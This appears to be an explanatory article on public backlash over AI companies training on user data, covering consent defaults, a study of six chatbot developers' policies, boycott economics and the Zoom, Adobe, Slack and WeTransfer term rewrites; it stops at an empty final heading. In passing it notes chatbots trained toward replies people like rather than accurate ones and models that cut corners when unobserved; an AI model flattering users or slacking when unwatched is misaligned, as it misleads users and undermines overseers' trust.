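# User backlash over AI training data and its effect on company incentives and safety practice

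## What user data AI companies train on, and what counts as consent

User backlash over AI training data is public objection to a company training AI models on what its customers write, upload or search for, or changing its terms to allow this. Since 2023, Zoom, Adobe, Slack and several other companies have revised their terms after such objections, and a few companies have also changed their products' settings. Most of the complaints concern privacy. But some of the companies involved also build the most capable AI systems, and the public has few ways to enforce the promises they make about the safety of those systems. Ordinary users have sometimes made such companies change course on data, so these disputes are a reasonable test of what public pressure can make them do.

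Most of the models involved are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A language model is a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a piece of text, and training means adjusting those numbers using examples. Developers took most of their early examples from the public web, but that supply is limited. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers admit they have already scraped as much English text as they can. Customers' conversations provide new examples that competitors cannot easily copy.

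They are also unusually revealing. King and colleagues give the example of someone with HIV. The diagnosis alone is sensitive, but in a conversation about treatment the person may also explain that they caught it from injecting drugs.

### From a conversation to training data

To answer a message, a chatbot company has to hold a copy of it on its servers, at least briefly. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company collects not only prompts but also files, photos and shared screens, transcripts of spoken sessions, the model's intermediate "thinking steps" and information from any apps the user has connected. Anthropic describes a slightly narrower scope in *Is my data used for model training?*, which states that the company may train on the entire conversation but not on the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user pastes that content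 into the chat.

Companies remove some identifying information from user data before training. According to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic detaches chats from the user's ID (such as an email address), then runs tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. OpenAI promises only "steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in its training sets in *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

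These measures don't make a chat anonymous, because someone who mentions their employer, street and illness is still recognisable after their email address is removed. King and colleagues report that journalists saw chat data that contractors were reviewing for Meta and identified at least one of the users.

Developers can then use the cleaned-up conversation in several ways. The simplest is to treat its replies, or improved versions of them, as examples and train the model to produce similar ones. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later responses.

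Conversations can also supply preference data, when users click thumbs up or thumbs down or pick the better of two replies. Developers commonly train a second model to predict which replies people will favour, then adjust the chatbot towards replies that model scores highly. This teaches the chatbot to give replies people like, which are not always accurate or good for them.

User data can also supply training tasks. A programmer who asks an AI agent to fix a bug hands over a problem, the relevant files and often a test that shows whether the fix works. An AI developer can then give a model the same problem many times and reward the attempts that pass. OpenAI has a separate setting for its coding agent, Codex, that governs training on "full environments", which presumably means something close to the whole working set-up rather than the chat about it.

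Finally, a company can train a safety classifier, a model that flags conversations that look like fraud, cyberattacks or other forbidden uses. Anthropic may use flagged chats to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules. Google lists "updating safety classifiers and model filters" among its purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic describe all these uses in general terms on their help pages, without saying how many chats go to each. So a user who is willing to help train a fraud detector, but not the next chatbot, has no way to know which one their conversation is mostly used for.

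### Retention, and three forms of consent

Retention is how long a company stores data, whether or not it trains on it. Public arguments often conflate retention with training, but an episode from November 2026 shows why they should be kept separate. McNeal (2026), in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, reported that Gemini users would soon be able to keep their chat history while refusing training. The same update will increase how long Google stores chats when a user turns history off, from 72 hours to around two months. The change benefited users who objected only to training, but was worse for those who had turned history off because they feared hackers or a court order.

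Consent to training takes three main forms. Under opt-in, the company trains on a user's data only if the user actively agrees. Under opt-out, it trains unless the user refuses. (Some authors use "default opt-in" for a setting that starts switched on, which is an opt-out.) Under bundled consent, the user must accept training to keep some other feature.

Companies have often bundled product features with permission to train on user data. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports that OpenAI tied chat history to training until April 2024. Google did the same in Gemini until the update that McNeal described, and it announced a similar separation for search history in *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History* (2026). Bundles can also include features other than history. In October 2026, Gemini users who switched off Keep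 activity, the setting that also permitted training, lost the connection to their Google Workspace files and could no longer assign Gemini tasks in a remote browser.

### The Stanford study of six developers

King, Klyman and three co-authors at Stanford University made the most careful comparison of these arrangements. They studied six American companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety and security: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, the six hold nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

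For each company, the researchers started with the main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links to any other policy that covered the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each service and collected the documents linked from the sign-up screens and settings menus. This produced 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. The researchers then coded the texts by hand, marking each passage that dealt with practices such as collection, retention, sharing and training. They took most of their categories from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the strongest state privacy law in the US, borrowed some from European law, and added their own for practices specific to language models. A second team member reviewed each person's coding. They chose not to use language models for the work because they did not trust them to be accurate enough.

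Their main finding is that all six developers appear to train on consumers' chats by default, though the original documents directly supported this for only four. Amazon's written policies didn't address the subject, so the researchers inferred its practice from a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Anthropic was still opt-in in May 2025 and was added because it switched to opt-out that September, before the paper came out. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Google offers a clear opt-out, with a "yes" in the summary table and a "no" in the text.

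Most of these defaults still held in autumn 2026. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a French survey from late September, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and xAI's Grok all trained on conversations by default, while Meta's rules varied by country. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reached the same conclusion about most major chatbots that week. Google's November update gave Gemini users a simpler way to refuse, but still did not ask them first. The evidence for Amazon is still the 2025 notice. The table's three middle columns give the coding by King and colleagues, and the last follows Begeek.

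| Developer and chatbot | Trains on consumer chats by default, 2025 | Clear way to opt out, 2025 | Keeps chats indefinitely, 2025 | Training default, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Varies by country |
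| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No | On |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | On |

The companies train on more than chats. Meta told users that it also trains on posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but not on private messages. Microsoft listed data from its Bing search engine, its MSN news site and people's interactions with adverts. King and colleagues concluded that four of the six companies probably train on children's chats.

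Business customers get the reverse default. OpenAI does not train on the inputs or outputs of companies that use ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API unless they opt in, which they can do for a single project or a whole organisation. Anthropic has the same rule for its commercial products, according to the business version of *Is my data used for model training?*. Some business customers also negotiate zero data retention, under which the AI company does not store their prompts and outputs after serving the request.

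Privacy by default comes with a business contract rather than with payment, so King and colleagues are slightly off in calling this a two-tiered system in which paying customers have it. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists the paid Plus and Pro plans alongside the free one as having training switched on. For Gemini, the anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found no distinction between paid and free plans in Google's help pages.

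All this matters more because most people don't change their settings. King and colleagues base this on behavioural research about defaults in general, which has repeatedly found that people leave them alone, especially when the effect is invisible. The wording of the setting may also discourage people from opting out. OpenAI labels its version "Improve the model for everyone", which the researchers regard as an attempt to make refusal feel selfish. They want lawmakers to require opt-in. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asks for less in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026). It says users should always be able to opt out.

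### What an opt-out leaves in place

Suppose a user does find the switch and turns training off. Several routes stay open.

Of the exceptions to an opt-out, feedback is the easiest to trigger. OpenAI may train on an entire conversation after one thumbs up or thumbs down, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a click (Mireshghallah and Li reported ten in 2025) and may train on it. Google collects more than the rated conversation. When a user with Keep activity off gives feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of chats, including any uploads and connected-app content, and keeps what it reviews for up to three years. Mireshghallah and Li consider the practice deceptive because a small gesture overrides a deliberate setting. That seems a bit strong, given that people press the button to tell the company something. Their complaint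 is stronger when applied to how much is collected, since a person who marks one bad answer may well not expect to share everything that came before it.

Opting out of training does not exempt a user's conversations from safety review. Anthropic may still analyse flagged conversations and train its Safeguards models on them. When Keep activity is off, Google still uses chats, with the help of human reviewers, to protect itself, its users and the public. There is a reasonable argument for this exception, because someone planning a fraud could otherwise opt out to avoid review. But users do not know what triggers a flag, so they cannot tell which of their conversations the company might keep or train on.

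OpenAI's opt-out also applies only to new conversations, and Begeek found the same limit across the big chatbots. If a Gemini user deletes their history, Google still keeps for up to three years any chats its reviewers have already read, because it no longer links them to an account. Nobody can simply delete a conversation from a model that has already trained on it.

The remaining gaps come from settings that cover less than a user might assume. Changing the ChatGPT setting does not change the Codex setting for full environments. Gemini's controls do not stop Google from anonymising chats and using the data to improve its services. OpenAI staff may still read chats to handle support requests or legal matters. Google does leave audio and video recordings from Gemini's live mode out of training unless the user opts in. All three companies also offer temporary or incognito chats that they do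 not train on, though they do not delete these chats immediately. In 2025, OpenAI was keeping them for 30 days.

### Consent and safety are different things

AI companies use the word "safety" for at least three kinds of work. The first is protecting user data by collecting less of it, deleting it sooner, and securing it against theft and employee snooping. The second is preventing misuse, which includes monitoring how people use a model to catch fraud or cyberattacks. The third is alignment, which means getting a model to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking.

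Protecting user data can make misuse harder to investigate. A company that deleted every chat after a day would protect user data very well, but it would have few records to review if someone had spent three weeks using its chatbot to plan a fraud.

Better consent therefore does not by itself make a model safer. When a company moves from opt-out to opt-in, its users gain control over their data, which is valuable in itself, but the model may remain just as useful to a fraudster and just as prone to cut corners on a task when nobody is watching. OpenAI argues that training on users' content improves its models' safety as well as their abilities. If that is right, each opt-out slightly reduces the safety benefit.

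Four questions help to sort the concessions that companies have made under pressure.

1. Did the data flow change? A concession is substantive if the company now collects, stores or trains on something different, or if the model now does something different. It is cosmetic if only the wording or presentation moved. Cosmetic changes can still be useful, for instance when the old terms claimed rights that the company had never exercised.
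2. Did the default change? A new opt-out switch alters the data flow only for the people who find it and use it. Moving the default alters it for everyone who never opens the settings menu, and they are probably the majority.
3. Can outsiders check it? King and colleagues could establish what six companies had promised in writing. Anyone with an account can confirm that a switch exists. Neither method reveals whether the company's training systems obey the switch.
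4. Did it last? In May 2025, when the Stanford team fixed the date of its documents, Anthropic had the strongest consumer default of the six. It had four months left to run.

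## How a change of terms becomes a cost to the company

A company that changes its data terms loses nothing until somebody notices and objects. The objection then has to spread and lead to something managers care about, such as departing users, lost business contracts, legal trouble or unhappy staff, but many complaints never get that far.

### Who notices, and how the news spreads

Few people read terms of service, so most users rely on a small number of readers to notice changes. These include journalists and members of privacy forums who read help pages closely. The tracking project Open Terms Archive also regularly saves copies of online services' terms, so anyone can compare a new version with the old one.

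*Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) describes changes the project found during 2025. LinkedIn began training on profiles and public posts in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong, with an opt-out for users there. Outside the EU, the UK and South Korea, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI tools to personalise adverts and other content, with no opt-out. A coalition of 36 civil society groups then asked the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend Meta's chatbot advertising. Such requests are one way that public attention to a change can create legal risk for a company.

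A tracker's records also help settle dates. S&P Global's *Are we the data* (2026) puts the start of LinkedIn's default training on users' posts in November 2025. According to Naidu, LinkedIn was already doing this in the US and everywhere else outside the five new regions. But trackers only catch changes in wording, so they would miss a company that began training under old terms that were already broad enough to allow it.

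The closest study of how such news spreads is a master's thesis, *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media Users Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), which followed 24 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) from September to December 2024. In October, X announced new terms that let it train AI models on users' posts. Posts about the risks to privacy or ownership drew 3.77 times as much engagement (replies, reposts and similar responses) as the accounts' other posts. The ratio was about 20 for artists and other creators, and about 30 for accounts Liu classed as news media.

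Liu blames X's recommendation system for favouring anxious posts but had no access to it, and people may just have cared about the subject. A more useful finding is that creators, scholars and developers each talked mostly within their own group, so a calmer or more technical reading of the terms had little chance of correcting an alarmed one. These findings rest on two dozen accounts, so the ratios are at best illustrative.

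### Exit, voice and private politics

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of what unhappy customers do. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Customers who can leave easily have less reason to complain, but the company has more reason to listen when they do. Lederman (2016) draws opposite predictions from this. Customers of a dominant company might complain more, because they have nowhere else to go, or less, because they expect the company to ignore them. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021), in *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, studied 4 million tweets to or about US airlines and found that complaints rose when quality fell.

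Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's terms can open an account with a competitor in a few minutes, but most of the big competitors also train on chats by default. Leaving a social network such as X is harder, because an artist who leaves loses their followers there.

Complaints can also become organised campaigns. *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003) uses the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company's practices without going through lawmakers or regulators. One of its examples is the campaign against Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage facility, in the North Sea. In 1995 Greenpeace activists occupied the facility with journalists, and German drivers began to boycott Shell's petrol stations. Sales there fell by 20 to 30%, the workers' representatives on Shell Germany's supervisory board expressed outrage at the plan, and Shell gave it up.

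Baron thinks companies are easiest to pressure when they sell to consumers who can easily switch brands. The threat can work before anyone switches, since Baron (2001), in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, attributes an activist's influence to the mere possibility that the public will join in. The Shell case also suggests that staff can add to the pressure. AI developers may be more vulnerable to pressure from staff than Shell was, because they depend on researchers whom competitors would hire, though one oil company is weak evidence for this.

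Baron thinks most boycotts probably fail, though people remember the ones that worked. He adds that counting failures understates their effect, because some companies change their policies to avoid becoming a target. He compares this to Congress rewriting a bill that it expects the president to veto.

Complaints about AI training data often have no organization like Greenpeace behind them. Thousands of people object at once, with no agreed demand and nobody to negotiate for them or decide whether the company's answer is good enough. The outcry ends when most people feel reassured or lose interest.

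### When a company gives way

The company's side of this can be put as a simple rule. Let V be the value of the data to the company, q the chance that people notice the change, E the revenue it would lose to departures, and L the expected legal cost. The company holds its policy while

V > q × (E + L)

Once the right-hand side is larger, the company has to give something up, and it picks the cheapest reply that ends the outcry.

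A hypothetical company stores people's documents, and training on them would be worth $10 million a year. If users found out, the company would lose $24 million in subscriptions and could expect $6 million in legal costs. It estimates a 20% chance that users will find out, so the expected cost is 0.2 × ($24 million + $6 million), or $6 million. That is less than the $10 million it would gain, so the company changes its terms to allow the training.

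Once somebody notices the change, the chance of discovery is 100% and the expected cost jumps to $30 million, while the value of the data stays the same. This is one reason a company that was counting on nobody noticing might retreat from a change only days after making it.

The company now has four possible replies. These figures are also invented, and assume that it loses 10% of the data if users get an opt-out switch and 90% if it has to ask them first.

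| Reply | Cost of making the change | Value of data lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the terms and publish a reassuring blog post | $0.2m | $0 | $0.2m |
| Add an opt-out switch | $0.5m | $1m | $1.5m |
| Move to opt-in | $0.5m | $9m | $9.5m |
| Stop training on the documents | $0 | $10m | $10m |

All four cost less than $30 million, so the company could afford to stop training altogether, but it has no reason to if rewriting the terms is enough. When outsiders cannot check what happens to the documents, they can hardly tell whether a rewrite comes with a real change, so the company spends $0.2 million on the rewrite and keeps the data.

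More anger would not alter that choice once the company had been caught, as long as the rewrite ended the outcry. It would matter earlier. If E doubled to $48 million, the expected cost would be 0.2 × $54 million, or $10.8 million, and the company would never have tried the change. To push the company further down the table after it was caught, users would need a way to find out that the training had continued. Trackers help mainly at the earlier stage, by raising q. If q were 40% instead of 20%, the expected cost in the original example would be $12 million, enough to deter the company.

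The rule leaves out a lot. Lying outright adds legal risk, so a company's cosmetic reply is more likely to be vague than false. And some rewrites are honest, because the old terms claimed rights the company never used, but users can't tell such a company from the one in the example.

Companies often respond to objections by first explaining or rewording their terms. In June 2025 users objected to new terms at CapCut, a video editing platform, which responded with a page explaining what had and had not changed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy, AI Fears Jolt Companies to Rewrite Legal Terms of Use* (2025). Zoom and Adobe rewrote their terms. Bloomberg Government also describes legal teams testing their messages with marketing and communications staff before a change goes out. This may reduce misunderstandings, but it also makes it easier to introduce an unpopular practice quietly.

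Companies were already responding to criticism this way before AI. McDonnell and Brayden King (a management scholar who had no part in the Stanford study of chatbot policies) studied 221 boycotts and found that the targeted companies made more claims about their good behaviour, which diluted the criticism without answering it. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) recounts how a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television programmes that the group considered indecent. The company responded with costly newspaper adverts defending its support for traditional American values on television. UT Austin's *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) describes boycotted companies moving to political tactics that are harder to trace, so activists can win a concession and end up knowing less about what the company does.

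### How many users leave

The rule depends heavily on E. Some evidence from disputes connected with AI training indicates that far fewer people leave than say they will.

The largest case is Reddit. In April 2023 the company announced that it would charge for its API, which outside software uses to read the site. Its chief executive's main reason was that AI developers had been training language models on Reddit comments for free. The charges also made independent phone apps for reading Reddit too expensive to run. Their users were furious, and protests briefly crashed the site.

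*Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, 2025) examined what these users did next, using comments made from January to November 2023 by 9,125 accounts that had posted in the forums devoted to six of the apps. The average number of these accounts active each day was 22% lower in the four months after the shutdown than in the four months before the protests. About 45% of those who had publicly threatened to leave did so. But comments from all users showed no visible drop in the ten other forums most popular with this group. Reddit, which had 73 million daily users, kept its policy.

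Some of the 22% would have left anyway. In the previous six months, about six people a day in the sample made their last comment, compared with 331 on 30 June, the day before the shutdown. These users were angry about losing their apps, not about AI training, so the study is better evidence of how threats to leave turn into departures than of how much people mind training.

At X, where users objected to AI training, Liu found that only about 20% of those who announced they were leaving stopped posting. The study covered 24 accounts, so that is a handful of people at most. Creators' posting peaked in early November 2024 and then fell below its earlier level. Liu interprets this as burnout from the dispute over terms, but the US presidential election was in the same week as the peak and gave many users other reasons to leave X.

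The strongest evidence concerns people who stay but contribute less. In August 2020 the photo site Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 nature photos that anyone could use to train commercial AI. It did not pay the photographers, who could opt out only by deleting their pictures or accounts. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares 8,298 contributors who had photos in the dataset with 3,754 whose photos met the same criteria but were not included. The researchers treat the selection as close to random because the database query that chose the photos had no set order.

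Affected photographers cut their uploads by about 38%, from 2.9 photos a month to 1.8. Few closed their accounts. By May 2023, about 4.5% of affected accounts had gone, against 3.8% in the comparison group. These rates come from the paper's regression results, since its text reverses them. Instagram activity did not change among the smaller number of photographers whose accounts the researchers could follow there, so the photographers had not simply lost interest in sharing pictures.

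The comparison is imperfect because affected photographers had uploaded about three times as often as the others before the release, and busy contributors may be more likely to slow down. Still, both groups' upload rates had been fairly steady for the previous 18 months, and the fall came immediately.

This kind of withholding is not clearly either exit or voice. It lowers V in the rule, because the company gets less new data, but it may not change E. Peukert and colleagues estimate that opening the whole Unsplash catalogue to commercial AI would have halved the flow of new photos. Chatbot users could similarly keep their accounts but stop pasting in anything personal, and a company that counted only cancelled subscriptions would miss the change.

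### Publicity and share prices

Research on older boycotts suggests that companies give way, even when few people leave, mostly to protect their reputations. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, King (2008) examined a sample of boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of media attention, and the effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined.

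His later study covered 133 boycotts of 177 companies over the same years. About a quarter of the boycotts won some concession, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). Targeted companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement, and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. Since newspapers had covered every boycott in the sample, the success rate for all boycotts is presumably lower.

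Protests show a similar pattern. BYU's *Stock prices drop when protests make headlines* reports that protests over a 28-year period cut share prices by 0.4 to 1.0% on average. The drop depended on the amount of coverage rather than the size of the protest. But in a 2003 review of studies on boycotts and share prices, Baron called the evidence largely inconclusive.

King himself explains in Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work* that the typical boycott has little effect on a company's revenue, partly because people keep buying what they are used to. He also thinks that with so many boycotts competing for attention, a company might do better to wait for the next controversy. E is therefore best read as the losses managers fear, which may be much larger than the actual losses.

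A good reputation makes a company more exposed to public pressure. Boycotts of highly admired companies got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked ones, and King advised the admired companies to concede early. Baron describes the same problem at BP, which had presented itself as the environmentally responsible oil company. When BP sought to drill in an Arctic wildlife refuge, Greenpeace campaigners used its own promises against it, and in 2002 it left the group lobbying for the drilling. Critics can do the same to an AI company that advertises its care with data or its concern for safety.

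There is much less evidence about disputes over AI training data. Bloomberg Government reports that lawyers and executives worry about reputational damage from badly written terms, but gives no figures for lost customers or share-price falls. King's percentages come from boycotts between 1990 and 2005, mostly over matters such as religion, race and the environment. It would be a mistake to estimate the cost of a week of social media backlash by multiplying an AI company's market value by 0.7%.

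### What users know and want

Many consumers worry about data privacy, and a campaign can draw on that worry. In a 2026 survey of US consumers reported by S&P Global, 51.3% named risks to their data privacy as a concern about the future of generative AI. It was the most common answer out of more than a dozen, ahead of fraud and job losses. A larger share, 77.6%, were somewhat or very concerned when trying digital products that required them to share personal data.

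Yet 54% had already used generative AI tools, and a third of those users did so every day. People can use something that worries them, particularly if every alternative has the same drawback. A company could therefore miss users' concern if it looked only at its usage figures, or expect far too many of them to leave if it looked only at the survey.

These answers measure worry, but they do not show how many people realise that their chatbot trains on conversations by default, or how many would give up a feature to prevent it. When eBay faced objections to its terms, its chief legal officer concluded that many users did not understand the way technology companies talk about AI, though that is only one executive's impression. If most users do not know about the default, the absence of complaints is little evidence that they accept it.

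### Why professionals and business customers count for more

Objectors who make a living from creative work have more influence than most. They have a direct reason to read the terms. An illustrator may fear that a model trained on her drawings will compete with her, and a video editor may have promised clients to keep their footage confidential. They also have audiences. Among the X accounts that Liu studied, creators wrote about three quarters of the posts about leaving, although they also made up more than half of the accounts.

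On Unsplash, photographers who advertised themselves as available for hire cut their uploads by about 1.6 photos a month after the dataset's release, compared with about 0.7 for other photographers. Losing these contributors' work would make a site less attractive to everyone else, so a count of departures understates the damage.

Business customers have even more power. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a company pays $3 million a year for an AI service, as much as 12,500 individual subscribers paying $20 a month. A single decision can end that contract. The customer's lawyers will usually read the terms before it signs, so the chance that the customer notices a change is close to 100%. In the S&P Global survey of organisations, 40% of multinationals used contracts to limit what their suppliers could collect and train on, compared with 27% of local and national firms.

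An AI developer also can't answer business customers with only a reassuring blog post, because they can ask for a written promise in their contract and sue if the developer breaks it. An ordinary user who doubts the post can do little except leave. In 2026, business customers objected when they learned that their data would be stored for misuse monitoring, and a developer has good reason to take such objections seriously.

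Ordinary users may get nothing from this, because AI companies already give businesses separate terms and can satisfy a large customer without changing anything for everyone else. Hirschman noticed that if the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the people who would have complained most effectively. Similarly, a business that has negotiated its own protection has little reason to argue about what happens to other users' chats.

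## Companies that rewrote their terms: Zoom, Adobe, Slack and WeTransfer

Rewriting the terms is usually the easiest way to respond to an outcry, and Zoom, Adobe, Slack and WeTransfer all did so between 2023 and 2025. All four also said that users had misunderstood them. That makes it hard to judge whether the backlash changed their practices, because a company that was never training on its customers' files would have had no such training to stop.

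### Zoom, 2023

In March 2023 the video-call company Zoom changed its terms without announcing it widely. Clause 10.4, which the IT association ISACA later reprinted, gave Zoom a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable, and transferable license" to customers' content. The permitted uses included "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing" (Mozilla Foundation, 2023). The change drew little attention until early August, when the technology site Stack Diary reported that the clause let Zoom train AI on customers' content with no way to opt out.

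The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported particular concern about therapy sessions and legal consultations held on Zoom. Zoom replied on 7 August that it did not train AI on audio, video or chats without customers' consent, and added a sentence saying so to its terms the same day. It said it had wanted the broad licence for services such as recording meetings.

Engadget's *Zoom reverses policy that allowed it to train AI on customer data* explained that the account owner consented to Zoom's AI features, and the other participants could then accept this or leave the meeting. A therapist could in principle have consented on a patient's behalf. The Mozilla Foundation thought Zoom's first few clarifications made its practices sound scarier.

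On 11 August Zoom rewrote the terms again and removed the exception that allowed training with consent. Zoom (2023) now promised not to use audio, video, chats, screen sharing, attachments or similar content to train its own AI models or anyone else's.

It is hard to tell whether Zoom's second rewrite stopped training that was already happening or only ruled it out for the future. Four days earlier, Zoom's chief product officer had said that the company improved its AI features using data that customers chose to share. This suggests that Zoom was training on some meetings, or at least planned to.

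The terms separately let Zoom train on "service generated data", which excludes calls and messages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Zoom clarifies its AI data collection practices* (2023), and Zoom did not rule that out in its 11 August post. Businesses, schools and healthcare providers that bought directly from Zoom had their own contracts, so the March and August terms did not affect them.

### Slack, 2024

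The dispute over Slack, a workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, was about a document that had barely changed. In May 2024 Corey Quinn, of the consultancy Duckbill, posted an extract from Slack's privacy principles. heise online's *AI training with messages* reported that the extract allowed Slack to train its "global models" on customer data unless the customer opted out. Employees could not opt out themselves; their organisation's Slack administrator had to email Slack, according to TechRadar's *Slack is training its machine learning on your chat behavior*.

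TidBITS's *Slack AI Privacy Principles Generate Confusion and Consternation* traced Slack's privacy principles to October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. The first version gave much the same examples and did not mention AI. But by 2024, many readers took "machine learning" to mean chatbots and concluded that Slack was training one on their private messages.

Slack said it had two separate systems. It uses customer data to develop its older models, which recommend channels and emoji and rank search results. Slack AI, an optional add-on, uses language models from outside suppliers. According to The Stack, Slack runs these models on its own infrastructure, and they are not trained on customers' messages and do not retain them. *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024), from Stanford University IT, told the university's users that the viral post was wrong about Slack AI.

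An engineer at Slack had already denied on social media that the company trained language models on user data, but critics wanted the denial in the policy itself. Slack has since added a statement to its *Privacy Principles* that it does not develop generative models using customer data. In the next sentence, Slack says its systems analyse messages, content and files to develop its other models.

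Slack explained the practice that Quinn had criticised and continued it. TidBITS thought it was fair to complain about having to opt out by email, though emailing was perhaps no worse than hunting through Slack's settings. The Stack reported that many users shut down their Slack workspaces, but gave no figure.

Slack told TechRadar that its machine learning uses de-identified data and does not access message content, yet its policy lists messages among the data its systems analyse. Both could be true if Slack first reduces messages to statistics and trains only on those, but customers cannot verify this.

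### Adobe, 2024

Adobe changed its terms on 17 February 2024. Most users found out in June, when a pop-up made them accept the terms before they could keep using its software. According to Thacker (2024), Adobe did not explain in the pop-up how or why it might look at their work. The phrase that caused the most trouble allowed Adobe to access content "through both automated and manual methods", as GZERO Media's *AI is changing the fine print on your favorite services* reported.

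Designers worried that Adobe would see work they had promised clients they would keep confidential, according to Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024). Others thought Adobe would train AI on their pictures. For *When the terms of service change to make way for AI training*, Tan spoke to Sasha Yanshin, a YouTuber who had cancelled his subscription. Yanshin compared Adobe to a hardware shop that sells someone a paintbrush and then claims to own the painting.

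Adobe answered that the phrase described screening for illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse. It said it trained Firefly, its image generator, on licensed and public-domain pictures, according to an article quoted in *Updated Adobe Terms of Use* (2024). Its general counsel, Dana Rao, said Adobe had never trained generative AI on customer content. This denial covered only generative AI, not other kinds of machine learning. The licensed pictures also included work from Adobe Stock, a marketplace for photographers and illustrators, so an artist who sold pictures there could have contributed to Firefly.

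Adobe released the new terms on 18 June, less than two weeks after the outcry, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* (2024). It put explanations at the top of some sections and added a video. Adobe says its terms now make clear that it does not train Firefly on users' content or claim to own that content. It presented the changes as clarification and announced no change to its screening or training.

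### WeTransfer, 2025

WeTransfer is a Dutch service for sending large files, popular with artists and photographers. In July 2025 it told users about new terms that would take effect on 8 August. Clause 6.3 of its *Terms of Service* (2025), in the version dated 23 June, gave the company a perpetual licence to use users' files, including to "improve performance of machine learning models that enhance our content moderation process". The company could also modify the files, display them publicly and develop "new technologies or services" with them.

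The Next Web's *How WeTransfer reignited fears about training AI on user data* (2025) reported that users, including the children's author Sarah McIntyre, feared that WeTransfer would sell their work or train AI on it. In *As artists rage over changes to WeTransfer’s terms of service*, Yavuz (2025) was also worried because he had used the service to send his immigration lawyers 200 pages of documents for a US green card, along with confidential letters of recommendation. The clause mentioned machine learning only for content moderation, but the rest of the licence was so broad that these fears were reasonable.

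WeTransfer said it had considered using AI for moderation but had never built or deployed it. A spokeswoman told the BBC that the company did not use any form of AI to process customers' content, according to PetaPixel's *WeTransfer Changes Policy After Concern It Could Train AI on User’s Photos*. WeTransfer's undated help page *Why do we moderate content* describes "automated moderation technology". This need not contradict the company's statements, since software can check uploads against a list of known illegal files without AI.

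WeTransfer replaced the clause within days. Under the 15 July version of its *Terms of Service* (2025), users grant only a royalty-free licence for "operating, developing, and improving the Service". The new version drops the reference to machine learning, the words "perpetual" and "sub-licensable", and the rights to modify and publicly display users' files.

WeTransfer's rewritten clause is shorter and narrower than both the disputed version and the licence that came before it. Yavuz found that the earlier licence had already let WeTransfer publish users' files and make new works from them, and most users had apparently not noticed or not minded. The rewritten clause does not mention AI training, and "improving the Service" could arguably cover training a moderation model. WeTransfer's promise not to train is instead in a summary above the clauses of its *Terms of Service* (2026), which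 by August 2026 stated that users' content "isn't used to train AI".

### What changed besides the wording

The table applies the four questions about data flow, defaults, checking and durability to each case.

| Company | Did the data flow change? | Did the default change? | Can outsiders check it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Possibly, if it had been training with account owners' consent | Yes, on paper | Only the wording | No known reversal |
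| Slack | No | No | Only the wording | No known reversal |
| Adobe | No, by its own account | No | Only the wording | No known reversal |
| WeTransfer | No, by its own account | No, since it says it had never trained on files | Only the wording | Yes, up to August 2026 at least |

Slack's change is the most clearly cosmetic, because the company openly kept the practice. Adobe's is also cosmetic if Adobe was telling the truth. Zoom and WeTransfer gave up legal rights, so their future managers can no longer rely on the old clauses.

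### Why companies might change only the wording

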